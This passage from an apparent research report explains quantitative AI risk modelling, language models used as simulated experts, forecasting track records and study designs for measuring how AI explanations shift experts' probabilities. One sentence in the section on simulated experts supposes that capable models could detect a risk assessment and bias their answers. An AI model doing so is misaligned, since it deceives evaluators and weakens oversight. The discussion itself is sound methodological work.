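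*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI. Analysts first choose a few representative scenarios. In cybersecurity, there are 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, so the researchers keep those that are plausible, common in the past or especially likely to benefit from AI. Each scenario has four kinds of quantity: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

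The analysts first estimate what these quantities would be without AI, using historical data where they can. They then match most of the quantities with a benchmark and ask experts how each would change if a model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. "Can solve" now means succeeding more than nine times in ten, which removes one ambiguity from the Cybench workshop. The experts give a lowest value, a highest value and their confidence in that range instead of a single percentage, as in IDEA.

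If an attack needs every step to succeed, its chance of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An attack with four steps at 50% each has a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of success. With 100 attempts a year and $1 million in damage per success, the expected damage is $6.25 million a year.

Because every quantity is uncertain, a computer repeats this calculation many times. In each round it draws a value for every quantity from a distribution fitted to one expert's answers, and the results together form a distribution of yearly damage. Using one expert per round keeps the answers of optimists and pessimists separate. If one expert gives 70% for each of four steps and another gives 40%, multiplying each expert's answers gives 24% and 2.6%, which average 13%. Averaging the two experts' answers at each step before multiplying would give 9%.

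Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch gross mistakes, but the test involved only one person and could not reveal errors that the analysts and the reviewer share.

### How errors multiply

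Small errors in the probability of each step can become a large error in their product. Suppose every step has a true 50% chance of success, and one analyst estimates this correctly while two others are ten points off at every step.

| Steps | 40% entered for each | 50% entered for each | 60% entered for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.60% |

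The estimate of 60% doubles the final risk if there are four steps and multiplies it by six if there are ten. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of four estimates is too high or too low by a factor of 1.2 at random, the final figure is typically off by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2.1 if all four are too high. But when one belief affects every step, such as group A's belief that skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks, the errors are likely to be in the same direction.

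Multiplication can also go wrong when each step's probability is correct on its own. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be strong, which gives each of an attack's four steps an 80% chance of success, or weak, which gives each a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives 6.25%. But the attack succeeds 41% of the time with a strong model and 0.16% of the time with a weak one, an average of 20.6%, which is more than three times the simple product.

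In principle, the method solves this by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. The right answers in the example would be 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, because each success makes it more likely that the model is a strong one. But an expert who considers each step separately will probably answer 50% for all four.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise most current risk models for assuming that their quantities are independent. They think this is rarely justified, because a language model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, however, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten. A risk modeller quoted in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* defends assuming independence,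 saying that experts would otherwise have to estimate the strength of each link too, and that it is unclear whether their guesses would improve the result.

Two of the researchers who proposed the method also worked on the workshop report, so the doubts it records are partly self-criticism. Participants worried that a very detailed model gives a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also noted that a model of a few chosen scenarios probably gives only a lower bound on the total risk, because it omits all the others. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but certifying that a risk is below a limit requires an upper bound. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

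### Language models in the role of experts

A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who understand both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models in place of experts. With a language model's help, they wrote detailed profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, then had a language model answer as each one. In each role, the model first analysed what a system that could solve the benchmark task would be capable of. It then set a plausible range, reviewed it for overconfidence and underconfidence, and gave a probability with reasons. The researchers averaged the five answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) suggests that this might work because language models have learned from a vast technical literature and have shown some calibration on other forecasting tasks.

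Murray and colleagues ran four validation tests:

- Difficulty: the simulated experts predicted from descriptions of the Cybench puzzles how long human teams had needed, and their predictions picked up real differences in difficulty.
- Uplift: they gave higher probabilities of success to attackers whose language model could solve harder puzzles.
- Changes to the scenario: their estimates moved in the expected direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defence.
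- Comparison with people: their estimates and reasons closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

Only the difficulty test compares the answers with known facts, and those facts are about solving times, not attacks. The uplift and scenario tests check that the answers are coherent, so an estimator that doubled every risk could pass both. Agreement with one group of people means little if groups disagree with each other as much as those in the Cybench workshop did. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that the human answers are themselves an uncertain standard. A further check also gave evidence of consistency. When the researchers described the same language models by their results on two different security benchmarks, the simulated experts' estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

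The workshop participants also saw a risk of circularity, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. If language models share a blind spot about their own abilities, using five profiles will not remove it, because the same model generates the answers for all five. More capable models might also detect that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers. Jackson and colleagues remain open to simulated experts, but want people to oversee them and researchers to test them on questions with known answers.

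Researchers can check parts of a risk model before any catastrophe occurs. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for uplift studies in advance and compare them with the results. One of their models predicts that a certain kind of ransomware attack will increase enough for security firms to notice once language models master a particular benchmark. Even if attacks did increase, it would be hard to identify the cause, because AI systems and criminals' habits change at the same time.

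### What resolved forecasts reveal

More indirect evidence comes from forecasts on related subjects whose outcomes are now known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in a field such as AI or nuclear weapons, and the others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall.

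Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
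| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These probabilities have an average log loss of 1.6 for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.69 for someone who says 50% every time. But faster general progress in language models would account for all four outcomes, so they are not four separate failures.

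Expecting more change made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For example, the experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. A risk analyst should therefore at least compare a panel's answers with a trend line where one exists.

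Accuracy on the 38 questions had no significant correlation with people's views on long-term risks, which is the most discouraging result for estimating catastrophic risks. The best short-term forecasters are on every side of the argument about human extinction, so organisers can't settle it by listening to them. Short-term skill may still be relevant to long-term judgement.

### LEAP and the Riemann hypothesis

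The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Repeated surveys with near-term questions slowly build the track record that risk estimates lack. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

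Some LEAP questions have no observable outcome, so panellists predict the panel's own future opinion instead. For one question, they estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI's development. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

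A question about mathematics had a clearer outcome. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median probabilities from 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But for 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%.

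On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that two organisations behind the checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

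The proof does not refute the forecast of 10%, because only a forecast of 0% would be incompatible with it. It is still evidence about how well calibrated the panel is. Suppose someone thought that events to which the panel gives 10% happen either 10% or 40% of the time, and that 10% was three times as likely to be the true rate. The proof is four times as probable if the rate is 40%, so the odds move from 3 to 1 in favour of the panel to 4 to 3 against. Different starting odds would give a different result, and a fair test would count every event to which the panel gave about 10%, including those that nobody noticed because they did not happen.

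The same event also gives the panel Brier scores of 0.81 for its 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The panel misjudged the date much more than whether AI could do it.

Even the score for 2027 depends on what counts as solving a problem. Some panellists gave low probabilities because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require at least two years between publication and a prize, as well as general acceptance by mathematicians. The score is 0.81 if the proof itself counts. If only a prize counts, the score is 0.01, because no prize can be awarded before late 2028.

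The proof, the tournament and the programming benchmark together suggest that panels tend to expect AI capabilities later than they arrive. That isn't a reason to raise every risk estimate, because some are conditional on a capability. The Cybench experts estimated how likely an attack step would be if a model could solve a certain puzzle, and the biosecurity experts gave their 1.5% assuming that certain capabilities existed. Faster progress means those conditions will be met sooner, but it doesn't show whether group A or group B was right about what happens once they are.

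## Collecting judgements before and after an explanation

An explanation of an AI system's output might be a list of reasons, a few similar past cases, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers compare the probabilities that experts report with and without it. But the two sets of answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and asking for the first answer can change the second.

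### Who answers, and when

| Design | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| The same expert answers twice in a row on each case | How far each expert moves on each case | Commitment to the first answer, second thoughts, guessing the study's purpose |
| The same expert sees the case again after some weeks | The same, with less pull from the first answer | Memory, practice, experts who drop out |
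| The same expert answers different cases with and without the explanation | The average effect on the same people | Sets of cases that differ in difficulty, habits carried over from one condition to the other |
| Different experts answer with and without the explanation | The average effect, including on people who never gave an unaided answer | Differences between the groups |

Asking the same expert before and after the explanation is the easiest way to see individual changes. If a radiologist moves from 40% to 65%, her skill, her habits with the slider and the difficulty of the case are the same for both answers. But she has looked at the X-ray twice, and might have noticed a shadow she missed the first time even without the explanation. She can also see what the researchers added to the second screen, and may change her answer because she thinks they want her to.

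Using separate groups avoids these problems because nobody answers a case twice, but it requires more experts. Suppose that average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across experts, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02. They need about 100 experts in each group. If the same experts answer in both conditions and their two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 20 experts are enough.

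### What a first answer does to the second

Fogliato and colleagues designed their study of dog X-rays to measure the effect of having radiologists record a judgement before seeing an AI tool's output. Eleven of the 19 veterinary radiologists saw the output together with the X-ray. The other eight first judged all 33 findings without it, then clicked a button to reveal it and could revise their answers. Both groups had the same information when they gave their final answers.

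The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 yes-or-no diagnoses, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the tool. Of the 70 revisions, 65 changed the diagnosis to match the tool's.

Final diagnoses matched the tool for 91% of findings in the group that saw its output at once and 89% in the group that answered before seeing it. The gap was wider for findings that the tool had flagged as present, which the two groups reported 71% and 65% of the time. Crossing the tool's 60% threshold for a flag raised the chance that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points if she saw the output at once and by 11 points if she had already answered.

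Asking the radiologists for a judgement before showing them the tool's output did not clearly make them more or less accurate. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, radiologists who saw the output at once were right 96% of the time when the tool was right, compared with 94% for those asked first. When the tool was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%. Asking first did not take longer, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

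The groups had only 11 and eight people, so some of these differences may come from who was in which group. The researchers had estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. The count of 70 revisions also omits changes that did not reverse a diagnosis, such as a move from 20% to 45% on the slider. Still, Fogliato and colleagues give good reason to suspect that a before-and-after study underestimates how much an explanation would influence people who see it from the start. If the finished product will show the explanation immediately, at least one group in the study should also see it immediately.

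### Showing the case again after a gap

A gap between judgements gives experts time to forget their first answer. Agarwal and colleagues asked 33 radiologists in Vietnam to read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions, each at least two weeks apart. In each session, they read 15 patients with the X-ray alone, 15 with the patient's clinical history, 15 with AI predictions and 15 with both. The researchers rotated the sets, so each radiologist eventually read every patient in every condition. If the radiologists had instead moved from the least help to the most, the effects of practice and fatigue would have been mixed with the effect of the help.

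Researchers can test whether people have forgotten the AI predictions they saw by checking whether their later unaided answers lean towards those predictions. The radiologists' answers moved towards a prediction only in the session that displayed it, which suggests that they had forgotten the earlier ones.

Two other groups of radiologists followed different designs to make up for the weaknesses of this one. In one group, 159 radiologists never saw a patient twice, so memory could not affect their judgements, but the researchers could not see how a particular judgement changed. In the other, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' cases without AI predictions and then the same 50 with them, which mixes the effect of the predictions with the effect of a second look. The researchers found across the first two designs that familiarity made radiologists faster but not more accurate, so a second look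 probably explains little of any change in accuracy in the third.

A gap is less useful when people learn something lasting from the explanation. A radiologist may forget an X-ray within two weeks, but if she has learned from an explanation that the model confuses ribs with fractures, she should still know it a month later. That knowledge would improve her next "unaided" answers about the model. In that case it is better to use separate groups, or to put the explanation last for everyone who receives it.

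### Separating the explanation from the prediction

An explanation usually comes with a prediction, and the prediction alone can change people's minds. If a radiologist's probability of pneumonia rises from 40% to 70% after reading "pneumonia, because of the shadow in the lower left lung", the word "pneumonia" may have caused the whole change. A study therefore needs to collect the expert's probability before the prediction, after the prediction, and again after the explanation is added. The explanation's effect is the difference between the last two probabilities.

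Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, ran a study of this kind with 116 clinicians. Each clinician diagnosed 14 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles, plus one repeated image. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers did not tell them the images were the same each time. The second time, they also saw an AI system's diagnosis. The third time, they saw the diagnosis with a list of the features behind it and outlines showing where the features were.

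| | Alone | With the AI diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Moles recognised | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of the two | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI diagnosis | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI diagnosis was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |

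In a study that compared only the first and last columns, the explanation would have appeared to raise accuracy by seven points. About six of those points came with the diagnosis, and the remaining 0.9 could easily be chance (P = 0.34). The explanation significantly raised confidence and agreement with the AI system. Agreement also seemed to rise when the system was wrong, though not significantly. Ratings from 1 to 10 cannot show whether the clinicians' confidence was too low before the explanation or too high afterwards.

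Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation increased confidence by 12%, although the average in the table rose by only 3.5%. They compared ratings image by image, and averaging the percentage changes probably inflated the result, because a rise from 4 to 8 counts as 100% but a fall from 8 to 4 counts as only 50%.

The stages also differed in ways unrelated to the help clinicians received. In the first, clinicians had to choose the features behind their diagnosis and mark them on the image, which took up to half an hour. The second took 10 to 12 minutes and required no marking. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so clinicians saw the explanation on their third look at the images. The explanation also showed whether the evidence for a feature was strong, which the second stage had not. A cleaner test would show the system's confidence in both later stages and have some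 clinicians repeat the second stage while the others received the explanation.

### When the target is the model's output

The three stages work when experts judge the true diagnosis. When they have to predict the model's output, showing them the prediction gives away the answer, but they can study predictions on practice cases first. One group studies those cases with the model's predictions, another studies them with predictions and explanations, and both then predict the model's output on new cases. Another option is to show the explanation of a new case without the prediction.

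In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed people 89 photographs, each with two possible labels, and asked which label an image classifier had given it. One group of 41 saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw a saliency map for each. Participants chose labels without stating probabilities, so the "probability" for an image is the share of the group that chose a label. These shares are enough to compare the groups, but they don't show how sure any one person was.

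Without the maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, which suggests they expected the classifier to label the images as they would. With the maps, their accuracy in predicting the classifier rose by 14 percentage points when it was wrong and fell by about three points when it was right. On 33 of the 89 images, people predicted the classifier less accurately with the map than without it.

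The overall gain was eight points, but it depends on the choice of images. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the 89, far more than anyone would accept from a working system. If the maps had the same effects elsewhere, a gain of 14 points when the classifier is wrong and a loss of three when it is right, they would give no overall gain for a classifier that is right 82% of the time and would do slight harm above that. The 82% figure is approximate because the three-point loss is uncertain. Since the overall effect depends on the classifier's accuracy, researchers should report results separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.

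Yang and colleagues also excluded people who finished too quickly, 9 from the first group and 13 from the second. They had set the minimum times in advance, at three minutes without maps and five minutes with them. This was reasonable because the maps took time to study, but different minimums can leave one group with more diligent people than the other.

A study can also ask a different question after the explanation than before it. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, asked eight people, seven of them radiology residents, to rate from 0 to 100 how certain they were that an X-ray showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The participants then studied four examples of an AI system's diagnoses, with saliency maps, and the map for the X-ray in question, before using a similar scale to predict the system's diagnosis.

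The difference between these answers does not measure a change of mind, because a radiologist who is sure that the lung is healthy, and sure that the system will wrongly report a pneumothorax, should answer 0 and then 100. Folke and colleagues instead tested whether the system's actual diagnosis helped to explain people's predictions after accounting for their own diagnoses, and found that it did.

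On average, the participants correctly predicted the system's diagnosis on six of eight X-rays. The system was right on only half of them, so a perfect diagnostician who expected it to agree with her would have scored four. The participants' higher score is encouraging, but nobody made predictions without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. The changes would have been easier to interpret if the experts had given numbers for both their own diagnosis and their prediction of the system's, before and after the explanation.

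### A new probability at every turn

When an explanation comes in stages, researchers can ask for a probability after each one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and revealed short quotations from it. In a "consultancy", one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge gave probabilities before any argument and at every turn, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was the logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

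Judges began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so they had no strong first opinion to defend. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Their final probabilities were also better calibrated after debates, with an average error of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 after consultancies. In every condition, they were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. When judges in debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

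Scores after consultancies were especially poor. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, they would have averaged about the same as answering 50% every time. The judges picked the right answer in three quarters of the cases, but their confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit.

Of the wrong decisions judges made after a debate, 25% came after a single round and another 8% came immediately after the judge switched sides. These percentages come from only about 24 mistakes, but stopping early is a natural result of overconfidence, since a judge who feels almost certain sees little reason to ask for another round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any switch.

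The debaters could see the judge's probabilities, so each report could influence the next argument. This may be useful in a debate, but a study measuring the effect of a fixed explanation should hide the reports from whoever provides it. The researchers also added consultancies only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over time. Their checks supported the result, but random assignment would have provided stronger evidence.

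### How radiologists combine a prediction with their own view

With answers from before and after, researchers can also ask whether people moved by the right amount. Agarwal and colleagues used a rule of the form

log(odds after) = b × log(strength of the AI evidence) + d × log(odds before).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. This ratio should be calculated only among patients who look the same to the radiologist, so that it measures what the prediction adds to her own information. Someone who combines the information correctly has b = 1 and d = 1.

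The radiologists gave the AI evidence too little weight compared with their own, so b was smaller than d, which was close to 1. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI system then gives a prediction that is three times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. If she treats it as independent evidence, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. But the prediction is based on the same shadow. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to her, it may be just as common in the healthy as in the sick, in which case she should stay at 10%. Giving the prediction half its weight would still raise her estimate to 16%.

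Neglecting the overlap between new information and what someone already knows can make a good judgement worse. Underweighting the new information could not do this alone, because someone who moves too little still moves in the right direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows in theory that an informative AI signal can worsen decisions when people misjudge how much it depends on what they already know.

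The results fit this account. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their answers 18% closer to those predictions, but on average their answers were no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the radiologist was uncertain or the system gave a disease a very low probability. They reduced accuracy when the radiologist was confident that the disease was absent or the system's probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the average error by 4%, so the experiment could detect an improvement.

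Telling people about the overlap did not prevent the mistake. The radiologists knew that the system used only the X-ray, had seen 50 examples of its output and had passed a comprehension test. An explanation could do better by pointing to the shadow that the radiologist had already considered, but it might also make the mistake worse. In the melanoma study, clinicians who agreed with the system's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons matched their own (a correlation of 0.09), even though matching reasons add less new information.

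### Can people trust AI predictions too much as well?

Other experiments found that people followed AI advice too readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

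This is consistent with the finding that radiologists underweight AI predictions, because people who give a generally reliable system somewhat too little weight can still be badly misled by errors that researchers plant. Studies need to include both correct and incorrect predictions, since any reliance looks like a mistake when every prediction is wrong and like good judgement when every prediction is right. Researchers also need to know how often the system is wrong in ordinary use.

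Habits can also change after a study ends. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using an AI system to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists accepted negative results more readily than positive ones. Their disagreement with the system fell sharply at first and then levelled off, which could reflect either learning or growing complacency, according to the paper. A single session with new users would have recorded only the early behaviour.

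### When people move and when they stay put

The most detailed data on revised probabilities come from Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI system arrives at its advice.) They recruited 377 Americans online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. For each face, the participant reported the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and then reported the probability again. Participants answered on a slider with no starting value, and a message reminded them that they did not have to change their answer. One report determined the bonus, and it was equally likely to be a first or a second report.

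Across the 60,252 pairs of answers, how far people moved depended heavily on their first answer. When the recommendation was "over 21", people who had first said at most 10% moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Those who had said 40% to 50% moved up by only about eight points, and those already above 62% hardly moved. The pattern for "under 21" was similar, and people who had first said at least 90% fell from 97.6% to 77.6%.

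Half of the participants knew how accurate the recommendations were. The system recommended "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under 21, so that recommendation should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. If the recommendation is independent of the participant's own impression, a first answer of 45% should rise to 69%, and one of 2.5% should rise to only 7%. Participants therefore changed answers near 50% too little and, by this standard, changed answers near 0% or 100% too much. The large changes may still have been sensible, because participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, so many answers near 0% or 100% must have been overconfident.

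On average, people seem to have treated "more likely over 21" as a request for a probability of at least about 62%. Those who were already that high didn't change their answers, and the others moved roughly halfway there, from 2.5% to 32% or from 45% to 53%. This description fits the averages better than multiplying odds does. Kovach and colleagues found that two rules of this kind predicted new answers better than the sort of rule Agarwal and colleagues had used. However, the radiologists saw the AI system's probabilities and not just a verdict, so each rule may suit its own setting. The average pattern also doesn't describe everyone, since fewer than half of the participants had a clear threshold beyond which they stopped changing their answers.

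Telling participants the accuracy rates made little difference to how they updated, so a short description of a model is unlikely to make people use it well. The results also mean that the average size of a change is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. If most experts start out confident and the explanation agrees with them, they will barely change their answers, even if the explanation is good. Comparing people with similar first answers avoids this problem.

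### Who gains from help

Researchers often want to know whether weaker or stronger experts gain more from help. Comparing each expert's unaided accuracy with her improvement gives a biased answer. Suppose a radiologist who is normally right 90% of the time scores 85% without AI predictions because of bad luck. If she then scores 90% with them, she looks like a weak radiologist who gained five percentage points from the AI system, even though it didn't improve her accuracy.

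Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, avoided this in a reanalysis of all 227 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' study. For each patient, Martin measured a radiologist's ability and calibration from that radiologist's other patients. When the reported probabilities were converted into yes-or-no diagnoses, accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI predictions to 90.6% with them. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy tended to improve more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation closer.

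The result for calibration is less robust than the one for accuracy. It was not significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration, or among the 33 radiologists who read every patient in every condition. It is also only an association, so training people to be better calibrated would not necessarily help them to use AI predictions. Other researchers could check the result with little extra effort by asking a few seed questions before the main task.

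### A protocol

1. Decide whether experts will judge the truth or predict the model, and keep that target throughout. Decide also whether the explanation will in practice appear at once or after the expert's own judgement.
2. Select cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, and record how often each kind occurs in normal use, so that the results can be weighted accordingly.
3. If there are enough experts, assign them at random to work alone, with the prediction, or with the prediction and explanation. If there are few, give each expert different cases in each condition and rotate the sets. Use repeated cases, at least two weeks apart, only if the explanations teach nothing that would carry over.
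4. If experts will answer several times on one case, send some of them straight to the last stage. Comparing their answers with the others' will show how strongly the earlier answers hold people back. Have others answer again with nothing new, as a check on second thoughts.
5. Tell everyone what information the model uses, how accurate it is and how many times they will answer. Keeping the later question secret would work only for the first case. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, likewise doubt that surprise questions work in experiments with repeated choices.
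6. Collect the first probability on a slider with no starting value, and save it before showing anything else.
7. Show the prediction with its probability and ask again. Then add the explanation and ask once more. Use the same wording and a blank slider each time, print the earlier answer beside it, and say that keeping it is fine.
8. Pay a flat fee, or pay for one answer drawn at random, with every stage equally likely to count.
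9. Record the time spent and whether the expert opened the explanation. At the end, ask whether she recognised any repeated cases and what she thought the study was testing.
10. Before collecting the data, commit to reporting the results separately for cases where the model was right and wrong, and for different ranges of the first answer. Measure experts' ability on cases that do not also count towards their improvement.

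## Scoring an explanation from the change in probabilities

To score an explanation from the probabilities people report before and after seeing it, researchers first have to choose a target. The target can be the truth, such as a patient's actual diagnosis, or the output of the AI model being explained.

### The truth or the model's output?

The strongest argument for scoring against the truth is that most explanations are supposed to help somebody decide something. A radiologist who can predict an AI system's mistakes helps her patients only if she also avoids those mistakes. A truth score rewards an explanation that exposes an error, and penalises one that describes a bad model so persuasively that people follow it. Also, people who can run a model don't need to predict its output. For this reason, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who judge explanations in *Would this change your answer?*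 by whether they help to predict a language model's behaviour, concede that doing well on their test is not useful in itself.

One reason to score an explanation against the model's output rather than the true answer is that people need to know what a model will do in cases nobody has checked. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves, describes a hypothetical model that truthfully explains that it refuses a request exactly when the request contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but the explanation helps an auditor predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept. Some questions may also have no true answer to score against, such as whom a runaway car should hit. Scoring against the truth could also reward text that has nothing to do with the model, such as a page from a medical textbook that moves a radiologist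 towards the right diagnosis.

If the model gives a single answer and it is right, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so only the model's errors can separate the two targets. In its study of explanations for a model that identifies birds, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore counts how often each participant picked the right species and how often they picked the species that the model picked. When the model is wrong, a participant may recognise the bird but not foresee the model's mistake, or the reverse.

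Which target comes first should depend on the explanation's intended use. If a doctor will make the final diagnosis, the explanation should bring her closer to the correct one. If a regulator has to decide whether the model may run unattended, the explanation should help the regulator predict the model's behavior.

### One case, four scores

A doctor considering three possible diagnoses might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before an explanation, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 afterwards. Here pᵢ is her earlier probability of diagnosis i, qᵢ is her later one, and t is the diagnosis that turns out to be true.

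The gain in log loss is the fall in log loss between the two reports:

ln(qₜ / pₜ).

The Brier score, the other proper rule, adds up the squared distances over all three options. The gain is the earlier score minus the later one.

The divergence of the later report from the earlier one is the Kullback–Leibler measure that also appears in the classical model:

q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + q₃ ln(q₃/p₃).

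| True diagnosis | Log loss before and after | Gain | Brier score before and after | Gain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.693, 0.357 | 0.336 | 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Second | 1.204, 1.609 | −0.405 | 0.78, 1.14 | −0.36 | 0.085 |
| Third | 1.609, 2.303 | −0.693 | 0.98, 1.34 | −0.36 | 0.085 |

The explanation helped if the first diagnosis is true and did harm if either of the others is. The Brier score worsens by the same amount in both harmful cases, while log loss worsens more if the third diagnosis is true, because the doctor halved its probability. The divergence is 0.085 whichever diagnosis is true, because it measures only how far her probabilities moved.

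The divergence does become useful when there are many cases. It equals the reduction in log loss that the doctor should expect if her later report is right: 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.085. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same relationship to choose which question to put to an expert. The expected information from a question is the average divergence of the updated beliefs from the earlier ones, if the updating is correct. Researchers can check the experts' updating by comparing the average divergence with the actual fall in log loss. If the average divergence over 200 cases is 0.085 but log loss falls by only 0.02 on average, the experts probably moved further than the explanations justified.

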